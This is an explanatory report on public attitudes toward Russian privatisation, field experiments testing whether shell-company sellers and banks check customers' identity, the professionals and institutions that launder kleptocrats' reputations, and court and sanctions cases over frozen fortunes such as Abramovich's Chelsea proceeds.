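Even Russians who had done well out of the new economy hardly defended it, so self-interest doesn't seem to explain these opinions. Kapeliushnikov cites an August 2007 poll by the Levada Centre, a Russian pollster, in which 11% of Russians were ready to accept the results of privatisation as they were. The figure was 13% in the highest income group, 14% among people who sympathised with the democrats and 2% in Moscow. Among independent entrepreneurs it was 10%, though the poll can't have included more than about fifty of them. A separate survey of owners and top managers of private companies the same year found 73% in favour of full or partial revision of privatisation and 17% against.

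Kapeliushnikov considers three explanations for such broad agreement. Russians might have kept a Soviet dislike of private property, they might be judging by what they gained and lost, or they might think that the new owners had cheated. He argues that ideology and self-interest explain some differences between groups but not why opposition is so high in all of them, which leaves the belief that the owners cheated. He imagines pollsters giving Americans the same facts about Russian privatisation that Russians have. The Americans would have nothing to gain or lose and no Soviet schooling, but he expects most of them would still condemn it.

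He may well be right, but nobody has run that poll, and his argument by elimination leaves out the country's institutions, an alternative that the 28-country survey suggests. In democratic and well-governed countries, entrepreneurs and professionals were much less keen on revision than other people. Under autocracy and weak government, Denisova and colleagues found no significant difference. They think this is because skilled people can't count on keeping what they earn where officials are free to take it. A Russian shopkeeper with a predatory tax inspector may have had no more reason than a pensioner to feel grateful for the market economy.

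### Paying for acceptance, or waiting for it

If a third of the public would let owners keep their companies for a price, a government could settle the matter by setting that price. Several Russians, including Khodorkovsky, proposed copying Britain's one-off tax on companies it had privatised too cheaply. Kapeliushnikov thinks the comparison is false because in Britain neither the government nor the buyers knew at first what the companies were worth, so the tax corrected an honest mistake. He asks whether a tax would have satisfied the British public if the buyers had turned out to have fixed the price with the organisers and had their competitors excluded on a pretext.

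The survey supports him less than he might like. In Russia 31.5% of respondents chose payment, and together with those who wanted no change, they made up half the sample. But a one-off payment has a further weakness, which Kapeliushnikov draws from a remark by Sonin. If parliament forgave the owners today in return for $3 billion, nobody could guarantee that it wouldn't pass another law tomorrow demanding a little more, and each time the owners would be weaker and more willing to pay.

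Time might repair a bad title even though money can't. Kapeliushnikov compares the 1990s with 1762, when Tsar Peter III released Russian nobles from compulsory service to the state but let them keep their land and the peasants attached to it. The peasants had understood the land as given in return for that service, so they regarded the nobles' ownership as illegitimate from then on. For a century and a half, until the revolution, village communes passed down the knowledge of which fields to take back from which family. (He admits that this is a simplified history.) The privatisations of the 1990s left no such record. An ill-defined group of people believes that unspecified owners took unspecified assets, and only the oligarchs' property is linked to particular names.

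On this account, most doubtful fortunes should become safer as companies change hands and people forget. The 2007 poll offers some support, since 61% of people aged 18 to 24 wanted privatisation revised, compared with 75% of all adults. But much of the difference comes from young people with no opinion, and only 16% of the age group accepted privatisation as it was. They may also have grown more critical with age. The most famous owners benefit least from forgetting, because people remember which companies they acquired.

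Kapeliushnikov also suspects that people who condemn privatisation are thinking less about the 1990s than about the developer whose guards rough up the neighbours, or the builder who threatens to burn down the cottages next to his site. If so, an owner would gain more by treating weaker people fairly in property disputes than by paying for a concert hall, but no experiment has compared the two.

### Courts, rulers and trading partners

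None of these answers had consequences for the people who gave them. Frye's managers had no stake in the factory, knew the facts for certain and would never meet the owner. A real owner has to get people to hear about his good works and believe in them, while his rivals tell a different story. A survey's wording can also affect the answers. In a 2006 Russian poll, surprisingly few of the people who wanted privatisation revised picked out loans for shares. Kapeliushnikov suspects that many did not recognise the official name, and that "oligarchs' privatisation" would have produced a different result.

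Such opinions probably affect courts less than any other institution. The Russian limitation law of 2026 gives judges no reason to consider an owner's contribution to the local hospital. Public opinion can still have an indirect effect by influencing which cases a government thinks worth bringing. Kapeliushnikov wrote in 2008 that any threat to Russian owners would come from the state, which could use the old grievance to pressure businesses or take selected assets, rather than from an angry public acting alone. The nationalisations since 2022 fit that prediction.

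Rulers may also treat good works as something owners owe them. In an unrepresentative 2006 survey of 210 Russian business leaders, officials and researchers, respondents often named pressure from the authorities as a reason firms took part in social programmes. Carnegie Moscow Center describes a political system in which the state believes it may claim the revenues of large owners because "they have to share". It cites an August 2018 proposal by the presidential aide Andrei Belousov to confiscate "super-profits" from chemical and metals companies. Where giving is half compulsory, a gift protects an owner only for a time. Yukos campaigned conspicuously to improve its image but still lost its property. Frye comments that the public hated its owners so much that perhaps no good works would have helped.

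Frye did find one sign that owners expect good works to protect them. Managers who said their firms provided public goods for the region were more likely to invest, even after he accounted for the firm's financial performance and its relations with the regional governor. If they invested because they felt safer, good works have a practical value whatever the public thinks. But the firms chose whether to provide public goods, so ambitious managers may simply do more of both. Frye also relied on the managers' own reports of whether their firms provided public goods, and he did not record how much they spent.

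Trading partners have money at stake, and Frye studied them in 2008 through survey experiments on 500 Russian businesspeople. *Promoting Property Rights in Russia* reports that a firm's good reputation increased their willingness to trade with it more than a 15% discount did. State courts also encouraged trade, and worked as complements to reputation rather than substitutes for it. The deals were hypothetical, though, and a firm can have a reputation for honouring contracts without having a clean past, as investors in Yukos knew.

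## Studies of the professionals and institutions that lend respectability

Unlike Frye's research, *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, tested firms that thought they had a real customer. The researchers posed as people who wanted to buy a shell company and recorded what the sellers asked about them before agreeing to the sale.

### How many sellers ask for identification

The researchers asked for shell companies, which have no staff or business but can own property and hold bank accounts. Most buyers have lawful reasons for wanting one. But if nobody records who controls a company, investigators who trace stolen money to it cannot trace it any further. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, therefore expects countries to ensure that authorities can identify the beneficial owner. In practice, this usually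 depends on whether the seller asked the customer for proof of identity.

The researchers invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails in their names to 3,773 sellers in 182 countries. (A later paper by the same team counts 7,146 emails.) Nearly every email asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the seller needed. The researchers chose at random which kind of customer wrote to each seller. The control customer came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. A second kind came from a country known for corruption, such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea, and advised on government procurement. A third kind worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities and was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen, a profile meant to suggest a risk of terrorist financing.

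About six in ten emails got no reply. Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of a government-issued photo ID, including the 22% that asked for no documents at all. The rest were split about equally between requests for a certified copy and refusals to do business.

The researchers ran a separate trial in the United States. The international trial included only 63 American firms, and its results varied with the customer.

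| Customer | Emails | No reply | Refused | Asked for certified identification | Asked for weaker identification | Asked for none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1,118 | 44.9% | 11.1% | 18.9% | 16.5% | 8.7% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 53.6% | 8.4% | 15.2% | 14.0% | 8.9% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 58.1% | 10.1% | 15.3% | 11.1% | 5.4% |
| Control, offering extra payment for secrecy | 381 | 49.9% | 12.3% | 14.2% | 17.6% | 6.0% |

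Sellers offered the procurement consultant a company without asking for any identification as often as they did the control customer. Findley and colleagues stress that fewer sellers asked the consultant for certified documents, but this is mostly because fewer of them replied. About a third of the sellers who replied asked for certified documents in each case, although international rules call for extra care with the consultant.

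To check whether silence was a way of refusing, the researchers sent the firms that had not replied a harmless note asking whether they were still in business. About nine in ten did not answer that either, so most of the silence had nothing to do with the customer. But 54% of sellers ignored the procurement consultant and 45% ignored the control customer, so a minority probably did screen out the consultant by not replying. The terrorism risk increased non-replies by more, and it also reduced the number of offers without identification.

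When offered extra money, fewer sellers asked for certified documents, but the share who asked for nothing did not rise. Findley and colleagues conclude that a significant proportion of sellers can be bribed to break the rules, which these figures only partly support. Telling sellers the rules made almost no difference, but in the American trial, mentioning the tax authority reduced the share of emails that led to an offer without identification from 11.1% to 7.6%.

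Surprisingly, sellers in rich countries were the most careless. A customer would have had to approach about 8 of them, on average, to get an offer without identification, compared with 12 in developing countries and 25 in tax havens. In the American trial, more than 40% of the firms that replied asked for no documents. Since poorer countries did better, Findley and colleagues think that rich countries can afford to enforce the rules but are unwilling to.

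### Ten years later, and the banks

Governments tightened their laws on company ownership during the following decade. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in 2020–21 with about 5,400 approaches. The share that led to an offer without identification rose slightly, from 8.7% to 10%. Requests for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, while refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. The researchers compiled a new, larger list of sellers, which may account for some of the change. Still, they found no sign that the new laws had helped.

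One reason may be that the main reform of those years was the public register of company owners, and officials did not check the entries. The British register listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Britain began to require identity checks in November 2025. The paper also scores the strictness of each jurisdiction's written laws in 2010 and compares the scores with how sellers there behaved in the first experiment. Sellers in stricter jurisdictions behaved better, but the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation.

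The team also tested banks, since a company is of limited use without a bank account. They set up 12 real companies and asked about 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries to arrange accounts for them, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). Banks were more likely to refuse or not reply when there were signs of terrorist financing. Otherwise, *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) found that banks hardly distinguished between risky and harmless customers. They also treated a company with revenue of $500,000 a year much like one with $30 million. The researchers suggest that bank staff follow routines rather than assess each customer. If so, having an account may be weak evidence that anyone at the bank approved of the owner.

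These experiments measure how easily a stranger can get a company or an account to hold assets secretly. But a well-known oligarch who wants to hold his assets openly has to deal with people who can look up his name. Evidence about those people comes from interviews, documents and published cases.

### Lawyers, publicists and estate agents

*The Rise of Kleptocracy* argues that kleptocrats now depend on Western professionals to invest their money and launder their reputations. It draws on journalism, court cases and earlier research, but does not say how many cases it examined.

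Estate agents earn large commissions and, when the article appeared in 2018, had little duty to ask questions. British agents had to identify the seller of a house but not the buyer. In the United States, the realtors' association had won an exemption from the disclosure rules. The US Treasury began to require the names of the people behind companies that paid cash for luxury homes, starting at $3 million in Manhattan and $1 million in Miami. According to the article, about 30% of these buyers or their representatives had already been named in a bank's report of suspicious activity. Banks file such reports on suspicion alone, so the figure does not show how many buyers were criminals.

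A formal background check can miss what is publicly known. The Norwegian company Hydro did business with TML, an offshore company that received profits from Tajikistan's aluminium industry. The check on TML "revealed nothing that was considered harmful" to its owners' reputation, although court cases in which Hydro took part had produced extensive evidence of corruption in that industry. The article suggests that such checks let a company say it followed the rules while still deciding for itself whether to do the deal.

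Other clients pay to be associated with respected people. A bank in Kyrgyzstan that moved billions of dollars for anonymous companies appointed three former US senators to its board. Tony Blair's consulting firm, whose asking price was reportedly £5.3 million a year, advised Kazakhstan's president on matters including how to answer foreign criticism after a deadly crackdown on striking oil workers in 2011. Such relationships can be hard to end. They may start as ordinary contracts and turn into mutual dependence as each side learns about the other's questionable or illegal conduct, according to University of Exeter's *Strategies of kleptocrats and their enablers are becoming increasingly sophisticated, experts warn*, which summarises another study by Cooley and Heathershaw.

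In *Professional indulgences*, Heathershaw, Prelec and Mayne (2025) summarise a long research programme that includes their book of the same year, *Indulging Kleptocracy*. Their evidence comes from case studies of clients from post-communist countries and the British firms that served them. They argue that these clients were welcomed mainly because of the work of professionals, only some of whom knew what they were helping with. They reject two other explanations, international politics and the power of the rulers back home.

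The University of Exeter's *Powerful legal and financial services enable kleptocracy, research shows* concludes from the small number of convictions that most of this work is probably not criminal. That inference is weak because convictions would also be rare if the authorities seldom enforced the law, and the same text describes under-enforcement. Case studies of clients whom British firms accepted also cannot show how many others the firms turned away.

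### Libel threats and political access

Some clients pay lawyers to stop others from writing about them. Chatham House discusses about a dozen people and companies with post-Soviet business backgrounds, drawing mostly on press reports and public records. In 2021 Roman Abramovich sued the publisher HarperCollins over *Putin's People*, in which the journalist Catherine Belton reported a claim that he had bought Chelsea football club at Vladimir Putin's behest. He called the allegations false. HarperCollins settled with him that December and amended the book. Three other Russian billionaires and the state oil company Rosneft also brought claims against the publisher.

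The threat of a lawsuit can be enough to stop publication. Cambridge University Press dropped Karen Dawisha's *Putin's Kleptocracy* because it thought the people in the book might sue, and said that even a successful defence would be too disruptive. An American publisher released the book in 2014. One British journalist estimated that at least half of the critical material about Vladimir Yakunin, the former head of Russia's state railways, never reached print, largely because of legal worries, though unpublished articles are hard to count.

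Lawyers answer that everyone is entitled to representation, including people the press dislikes. They have a point, because a newspaper can be wrong about a rich man, and he should be able to challenge it in court. Critics reply that some claimants don't need to win, because a long and expensive case is enough to silence the writer. They call these cases strategic lawsuits against public participation, or SLAPPs. A justified claim and a SLAPP can look much the same at first, and both cost the publisher a great deal. After Parliament made libel law easier on defendants in 2013, some claimants turned to privacy and data protection law.

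Wealthy newcomers can also get close to politicians. Only British citizens, including naturalised ones, and British companies may give to British parties. Lubov Chernukhina, the wife of a former Russian deputy finance minister, gave the Conservative Party more than £2.1 million after she became a citizen, enough to attend monthly meetings with the prime minister. Her lawyers said her donations had never been tainted by Kremlin or any other influence. Between 2010 and 2019 the party received more than £3 million from donors with a Russian business background. Chatham House's evidence shows that the donors got access, but not that they got any decision in return.

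### How universities check their donors

For their study of gifts to universities, Cooley and colleagues wrote to the 24 members of the Russell Group, an association of leading British universities, and to 20 leading American universities. Seventeen British universities answered, but most American administrators would not. The researchers received 18 written responses in total, which implies that only one came from the United States. They also interviewed 13 university officers.

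The British universities reported formally rejecting between zero and four gifts each in the past year. The officers explained that they usually dropped a doubtful donor before his offer reached a committee. If so, the number of rejections is a poor measure of how strict a university is. Chatham House adds that only seven of the 24 had both public ethical guidelines and an independent gifts committee. Some British universities closely examined any gift above £10,000, while at some of the richest American ones a "large gift" started at $10 million.

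The officers said they feared bad publicity more than dirty money, and a scandal elsewhere could change their view of a donor overnight. Staff who researched donors often did so to work out how to approach them, not where the money came from. One interviewee saw an advantage in how little a university could learn about a foreign donor, because if a scandal followed, "we can say that we honestly did not know".

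Cambridge's dealings with Dmytro Firtash followed the usual order. He gave the university more than £6 million, and in 2012 it awarded him its medal for outstanding philanthropy. After the United States indicted him the following year, the university froze a further donation of £1.95 million until the case was resolved. Journalists had written about his gas business well before the medal, which is why he had already tried to sue the Kyiv Post.

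### The Sackler name

The Sackler family lost some of its honours decades after making the gifts that earned them. The Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York opened its Sackler Wing in 1978 with money from the brothers Arthur, Mortimer and Raymond Sackler. Purdue Pharma, owned by the families of Mortimer and Raymond, began selling the opioid painkiller OxyContin in 1996. In 2007 a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to misleading doctors and patients about the risk of addiction.

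The guilty plea did the family's name little harm at first. The Victoria and Albert Museum in London opened a Sackler Courtyard ten years later. In late 2017, American magazines published long articles that connected the donors with the drug. The photographer Nan Goldin, who had been addicted to OxyContin, began leading protests inside museums. In 2019 the National Portrait Gallery in London and a Sackler trust called off a planned gift of £1 million, and the Louvre took down the Sackler name. The Metropolitan Museum removed it in 2021, and the Guggenheim, the Tate and the Victoria and Albert followed in 2022.

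No prosecutor had charged a member of the family with a crime when these institutions acted, and the family has denied wrongdoing. The family also paid for the Metropolitan's wing long before OxyContin existed, so the museum was judging the owners' later conduct rather than the source of the gift. It is harder to say what should happen to Arthur's name, because he died in 1987 and his heirs had no stake in the drug. Harvard decided in 2024 to keep his name on a museum.

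The institutions that removed the Sackler name generally kept the money, so the family lost honour but no property. Lawsuits over opioids, by contrast, led to a settlement in which family members agreed to pay up to $7 billion.

Russian donors lost their standing much faster. *Waking up to Reputation* (National Endowment for Democracy, 2022) reports that the invasion of Ukraine forced a wide range of cultural institutions, including the Guggenheim, to reconsider their part in reputation laundering. Vladimir Potanin, who had proposed the loans-for-shares scheme, had been a Guggenheim trustee for some twenty years. He left the board within about a week of the invasion, though nothing new had come out in that time about how he acquired Norilsk Nickel.

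### "The money does good" and "we are not a court"

Institutions that accept money of doubtful origin often argue that it will do good wherever it came from, as defenders of Rockefeller's $100,000 gift did in 1905. A senior scholar of Ukrainian studies at Cambridge defended Firtash's gifts by arguing that the donor had no say in how the university used them.

The argument that the money does good is strongest when nobody else has a claim to it. If a ruler's son took the money from his country's treasury, the people of that country have a better claim to it than students in London. The donor also gets something in return, such as a medal or a line to quote in a lawsuit. A university could avoid that by accepting the money without publicity, as Washington Gladden suggested, but secrecy has its own problems. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology accepted gifts from the financier Jeffrey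 Epstein after his 2008 conviction for a sex offence, and staff recorded some of them as anonymous. Epstein still got to meet the scientists, and the secrecy made the scandal worse when the gifts became public.

The other defence is that a university or museum cannot act as a court. It can't compel anyone to produce documents, and Cooley and colleagues admit that it is hard to decide whether rumours, substantiated allegations, an indictment or a conviction should be enough to rule out a donor. If rumours are enough, a donor's business rivals can ruin him by spreading them. Some universities also rate risk by country, which puts an honest donor from a corrupt country under suspicion before anyone has investigated him.

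The reply is that an institution needs less proof to refuse a gift than a judge needs to send someone to prison, because refusal is not a punishment and nobody has a right to a named professorship. Insisting on a conviction would also favour donors who control the courts in their home countries. *The Rise of Kleptocracy* suggests asking whether corruption is more likely than not, and notes that no regional expert would have called it unlikely in Tajikistan's aluminium industry. The museums that removed the Sackler name did so without waiting for a conviction, which makes it harder for them to say that they must wait for one with other donors.

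A lower standard of proof works only if the evidence is available. Most British universities told Cooley and colleagues that they check donors themselves, using published sources. A donor whose lawyers have kept critical articles out of the newspapers will therefore look cleaner to a gifts committee.

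## Court and sanctions records of fortunes that were frozen or taken

Governments and courts can freeze or confiscate a fortune, a power that the museums that removed the Sackler name did not have over the family's money. A freeze stops an owner from using his property, while a confiscation transfers it to the state. In November 2026, Roman Abramovich still owned billions of pounds that he had been unable to use since the spring of 2022.

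### From a freeze to a confiscation

Ministers impose a sanctions freeze by defining a class of people, such as leading businesspeople in industries that fund the Russian government, and naming those they think belong to it. Banks must then block the accounts of everyone named. No judge approves the list beforehand, and nobody has to show that the people on it committed a crime. An owner can sue afterwards, and the government then has to show that he fits the description. If he wins, or if ministers drop his name, he can use his property again.

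Prosecutors can also freeze assets to stop a suspect from moving them before his case ends. In Jersey, a self-governing British island with a large trust industry, lawyers call such an order a *saisie judiciaire*. It places the property with the court's executive officer, according to the JCPC, the London court that hears final appeals from the island.

The state needs a further order to keep frozen property. The Basel Institute on Governance, a Swiss anti-corruption organisation, describes the sequence in the case of the Indonesian banker Robert Tantular. In July 2013 Indonesia asked Jersey to freeze the assets of a trust connected to him, and the Royal Court did so the next month, before any court had ordered their confiscation. An Indonesian court convicted Tantular in September 2014, and the dispute with his family over the Jersey freezes later reached the Judicial Committee of the Privy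 Council (JCPC).

The authorities generally have to prove more to take more. This is roughly how English law works, and other countries' rules differ in detail.

| Measure | What the authority must show | What happens to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions freeze | He fits a published description, such as owning a large stake in an important industry | He keeps title but needs a licence to use or sell the property |
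| Prosecutor's freeze | Reasonable grounds to suspect a crime, and usually a risk that he will move the money | He loses the use of the property until the case ends |
| Confiscation after a conviction | The crime, beyond reasonable doubt, and then how much he probably gained from it | He must pay that sum, if necessary by selling what he owns |
| Confiscation without a conviction | The property probably came from crime | He loses the property but gets no criminal record |

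### The Chelsea money

Abramovich announced on 2 March 2022, within a week of the invasion of Ukraine, that he would sell Chelsea football club and give the net proceeds to victims of the war. Britain sanctioned him eight days later. British officials said at the time that Evraz, his steel company, could have supplied steel for Russian tanks (The Moscow Times, *EU Court Rejects Abramovich’s Latest Challenge to Sanctions*, 2026). The sanctions meant he needed the government's permission to sell the club, which it gave only on condition that he received none of the money.

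A consortium led by the American investor Todd Boehly and Clearlake Capital bought Chelsea that May for £2.5 billion. The buyers held back £150 million of this until 2027 to cover possible fines over the club's conduct under Abramovich. The rest went into a frozen account at Barclays in the name of Fordstam, the company he had used to own the club.

The money is still there because the two sides disagree about who should benefit. The British government wants all of it spent in Ukraine. Abramovich wants to help everyone the war has harmed, including wounded Russian soldiers, according to Dagens PS's *Abramovitj tar Chelsea-miljarder till Europadomstolen*, a Swedish report that draws on The Guardian. Tom Keatinge, who studies financial crime at the Royal United Services Institute in London, has suggested that Abramovich has another motive, because the Kremlin would hardly welcome billions going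 to Ukraine.

Reeves (2025), the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told Parliament on 17 December that her officials had licensed the transfer of more than £2.5 billion to a new charitable foundation. Abramovich had to accept the licence's terms before the money could move, according to The Kyiv Independent's *UK tells Abramovich to give Chelsea money to Ukrainian cause*. The government gave him 90 days to do so, and he let the deadline pass in March 2026.

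Abramovich's lawyers had meanwhile written to the government that the funds, "although currently frozen", remained Fordstam's property and that he owned Fordstam. They added that ministers could start formal proceedings if they thought they had grounds to confiscate the money, and that he would contest them. Sports Mole's *Why Roman Abramovich is under investigation in British crown dependency* quotes the letter. The lawyers are right that a freeze, unlike a confiscation, does not change who owns the money.

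The promised gift may also be much smaller than £2.5 billion. Fordstam's accounts record a debt of £1.4 billion to Camberley International Investments, a Jersey company linked to Abramovich that lent Chelsea money while he owned the club. Repaying this loan would leave about £987 million for charity, according to Goal's *Roman Abramovich not obliged to donate full £2.35bn from Chelsea sale*, which relays a report in The Times. More than half of the sale price would then go to the Jersey company.

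In November 2026 a Treasury minister, Lord Pitt-Watson, told the House of Lords that the government was "fully prepared to go to court if necessary" to enforce the commitment made at the sale of Chelsea. *Chelsea sale funds earn £103m as government presses Abramovich* (Gallagher, 2026) also reports that the frozen money earned £102.8 million in interest in the year to June 2025, a return of about 4%. Because the threatened lawsuit would be about a promise, the government could win without showing that the money was dirty or that Abramovich had acquired the club improperly.

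### The Jersey investigation

Jersey's case does concern the origin of Abramovich's wealth. Investigators are looking into allegations that he paid bribes in the 1990s to acquire Sibneft, the oil company sold under the loans-for-shares scheme, and into whether he breached sanctions in 2022. He bought Sibneft for around $100 million and later sold 73% of it to Gazprom for $13 billion, according to The Moscow Times' *Billionaire Abramovich Faces Jersey Money Laundering and Sanctions Probe* (2026). He denies wrongdoing.

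Jersey sanctioned Abramovich on 10 March 2022, and on 12 April its Attorney General applied for a saisie, a court order freezing assets. The Royal Court froze more than $7 billion in assets allegedly linked to him. Police searched premises in St Helier the same day, but in November the force admitted obtaining the warrants unlawfully, agreed to pay damages and apologised, as Jersey Evening Post's *Details of legal battle between Abramovich and Jersey revealed* (2025) recounts. The Bailiwick Express, another local outlet, reported that the police chief told the court the copies of the evidence no longer existed.

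Abramovich's assets stayed frozen despite the unlawful searches. Jersey's Court of Appeal dismissed one of his challenges in June 2025, according to *JERSEY- Five Abromovich cases released today*, a summary by the compliance consultancy Comsure. More than £5 billion was still frozen in October 2026. *‘Put your cards on the table’, Abramovich’s lawyer tells Jersey ministers* (Sharp, 2026) reports that by then his lawyers were also arguing in court that ministers should explain why they were withholding his personal data on national security grounds.

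Prosecutors will find it hard to prove bribery in a Russian auction thirty years later, especially since they cannot expect help from Moscow, but they can look for evidence in other countries. Jersey asked Switzerland for bank records in June 2022, and a Swiss court eventually rejected Abramovich's attempt to block the transfer. Police in Cyprus opened an inquiry in October 2026, after journalists alleged that the accountants Deloitte Cyprus had helped falsify documents to conceal Abramovich's wealth and evade tax, according to Bailey (2026), in *Cyprus police open investigation into financial affairs of Roman Abramovich*.

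Boris Berezovsky sued Roman Abramovich in London for more than $5 billion, claiming to have been a partner in Sibneft. Abramovich testified that he had paid Berezovsky for political protection, not for a share of the company, and in 2012 the judge believed him. His successful defence was also evidence of how closely the growth of his fortune had depended on political favour. That does not make the payments bribes, and Jersey has not charged him with anything.

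If Jersey proved its case, the Camberley loan might count as proceeds of crime. Jersey could then claim £1.4 billion that the British government wants to spend in Ukraine.

### Why the European judges upheld his listing

The European Union's freeze is based on Abramovich's shareholdings in Evraz and Norilsk Nickel, not on the Chelsea promise or Sibneft. Both companies are in industries that bring the Russian government substantial revenue, and Evraz got about two-thirds of its own 2021 revenue from steel. On 9 September 2026 the General Court of the European Union rejected Abramovich's challenge for the third time, after defeats in December 2023 and September 2025. He had argued that the Council, which represents the member governments, wanted to exploit his fame. The judges found that it had simply applied its criteria to his shareholdings.

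So the court did not need to consider how Abramovich had acquired the shares. Someone who had bought them honestly would have met the same criteria, and someone who had stolen a restaurant chain might not have. Abramovich also complained that the Council's working groups had made the decision, but the judges replied that the groups had only prepared it.

The court added that Abramovich had not shown he was unable to sell his Evraz shares. If a freeze depends on what an owner holds now, he may be able to end it by giving up the holding, though in wartime he would probably need a buyer the Kremlin accepted.

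### Giving up the business, or seeming to

Some owners have got off the EU sanctions list by leaving their companies. The General Court annulled decisions to keep Dmitry Pumpyanskiy, a former chairman of the pipe maker TMK, on the list, because the Council had relied on "the mere fact" that he had held relevant posts a year earlier (Euronews, *EU court annulled Council's Pumpyanskiy decision on eve of Russia sanctions rollover*, 2025). His wife and son had also won their cases (Agence Europe, *Appeals by three members of Pumpyanskiy family upheld by General Court*).

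The court took a similar view of the businessman Mikail Gutseriev in May 2026. The Council had listed him for supporting and benefiting from Alexander Lukashenko's government in Belarus, but the judges held that the Council was wrong to think he still did so when it renewed the listing. Blackstone Chambers, whose barristers represented him, published the key passage. An owner's past counts for little under these rules, so a rigged auction in 1995 is not grounds for listing him, and an old friendship with a dictator may not be enough to keep him listed.

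German Khan, a co-founder of Alfa Group, which owns Alfa-Bank, one of Russia's largest private banks, had less success. The General Court dismissed his challenge on 4 June 2025 (Agence Europe, *EU General Court dismisses appeal of Russian businessman*). It ruled against Alfa-Bank the same day (Pingen, 2025, *CJEU Rulings on Restrictive EU Measures against Russia*). Khan appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, and lost again in November 2026.

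After Britain and the EU froze German Khan's assets in March 2022, he and three partners sold their investment company A1 to its chief executive, Alexander Fain, for 100,000 roubles, about $1,210. Fain said that A1 owed more than it owned, and a valuer had put its worth at one rouble. But England's High Court found that the valuation had left out $20 million in legal claims, £4 million that A1 had lodged with a court and £1 million that its lawyers held, according to The Moscow Times' *EU Court Rejects Russian Billionaire German Khan’s Sanctions Appeal* (2026).

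The High Court suggested that the former owners might have kept control. In September 2026 the Council went further and called the sale a sham. UA.News' *The EU Court upheld sanctions against Herman Khan* treats the English ruling as confirming this, which seems too strong. The word "sham" comes from the governments that froze Khan's assets. His appeal concerned a judgment from the year before, so the European judges probably did not have to decide whether the word was accurate.

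Many rich owners hold their property through trusts, in which a trustee legally owns and manages the assets for someone else. Italian authorities froze several companies and a yacht that belonged to trusts because they thought the assets really belonged to sanctioned Russians. The companies objected that these Russians had no control. According to the Ukrainian news site Online.UA, the Court of Justice held in 2026 that governments may freeze such assets even without a direct legal link to the sanctioned person, and that control includes every form of power or influence over the assets.

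The court limited this on 3 September 2026. It ruled that autocratic rule alone is not a good enough reason to freeze the assets of firms linked to Russia, and that national authorities need solid, objective proof of actual control, as Euronews reported in *Putin's autocratic regime not enough to freeze assets of Russia-linked companies* (2026). Some authorities had reasoned that the ruler of an autocracy can control any company he likes. The ruling is consistent with the earlier one, since control can take any form and still require proof.

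A front protects an owner, such as the cement director whose cousin held the papers, only while nobody can show that the owner gives the orders. But he has to give orders if he wants to run the business for long.

Switzerland, where many Russian owners kept money, adopted most of the EU's sanctions in 2022. On 1 July 2026, its highest court upheld the freeze on a Russian metals magnate's assets, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss high court upholds asset freezes for Russian metals oligarch* (2026).

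### Two names come off the list

Mikhail Fridman was Khan's partner in Alfa Group and sold his share of A1 in the same deal. On 22 September 2026, EU governments took Fridman and the mining magnate Alisher Usmanov off the sanctions list, though no judge had ordered them to, and left Khan on it.

Any member state could veto the renewal of the EU sanctions list. Slovakia asked for Fridman and Usmanov to be removed, and if the governments had failed to agree, the entire list would have lapsed, according to Il Foglio's *The EU has finally removed Putin’s oligarch friends from the blacklist* (2026). Luxembourg, which Fridman was suing for a huge sum, supported him. France supported Usmanov and in exchange obtained a pardon for a French citizen convicted in Azerbaijan, as Meduza's *‘A triumph of money, filth, and hypocrisy’* (2026) reported. "What has changed? Nothing," said Ukraine's foreign minister,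 Andrii Sybiha. After their removal, the two men could recover assets worth several billion euros.

Usmanov had already settled two cases with German prosecutors. The Insider's *EU extends Russia sanctions for three years* reports that Frankfurt closed a money-laundering investigation in November 2024 after he paid €4 million, and that Munich dropped a sanctions case the next year after he made a large charitable payment. Forbes puts his fortune at $14 billion, so the Frankfurt payment was about 0.03% of it. Neither case ended in a conviction, and he has denied any association with Putin.

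These removals support the view that political tolerance is the least dependable of the four things an owner needs, though here it changed in the owners' favour. Abramovich lost three times in court despite having excellent lawyers, while Fridman and Usmanov got what they wanted when particular governments had their own reasons to help them.

### Unexplained wealth orders

Britain introduced unexplained wealth orders in 2018 to deal with property of doubtful origin when the evidence of a crime was abroad. The High Court can make an order against someone who holds property worth more than £50,000 if their known lawful income seems too small to have paid for it. The holder must also be a foreign politician or senior official, a relative or associate of one, or someone with suspected links to serious crime.

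The order requires the owner to explain how he paid for the property, but it does not take the property from him. If he fails to answer and has no good excuse, a court in later proceedings will presume that the property came from crime unless he proves otherwise. If he answers, the National Crime Agency still has to make its own case, but it can check his explanation.

Zamira Hajiyeva was the first person to receive an unexplained wealth order. Her husband, the former head of the state-controlled International Bank of Azerbaijan, had been sentenced by an Azerbaijani court to 15 years in prison for defrauding it. She had spent about £16 million at the London department store Harrods over a decade, and the orders covered a house nearby and a golf club in Berkshire that had together cost about £22 million. She argued that her husband's trial had been unfair, but the Court of Appeal upheld the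 order on the house in 2020. Even though her husband was in prison in Azerbaijan, it took the National Crime Agency six and a half years to reach a settlement, in August 2024, for about 70% of the value of the two properties.

The agency lost *National Crime Agency v Baker* in April 2020. It had obtained orders against three London homes worth more than £80 million, arguing that Rakhat Aliyev, a disgraced Kazakh official who had died in an Austrian jail, had paid for them with criminal money. The owners turned out to be his former wife, Dariga Nazarbayeva, and their son. Nazarbayeva was the daughter of Kazakhstan's first president and chaired its senate at the time. Their lawyers gave the agency a detailed account of where the money had come from. Mrs Justice Lang cancelled the orders because the agency had not properly considered this account, and added that complicated offshore ownership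 is not in itself a reason to suspect a crime.

The agency faced a bill of about £1.5 million for the other side's costs. By early 2022 it had obtained only nine orders, in four investigations. Parliament then limited the costs the agency would have to pay if it lost a case in which it had acted reasonably.

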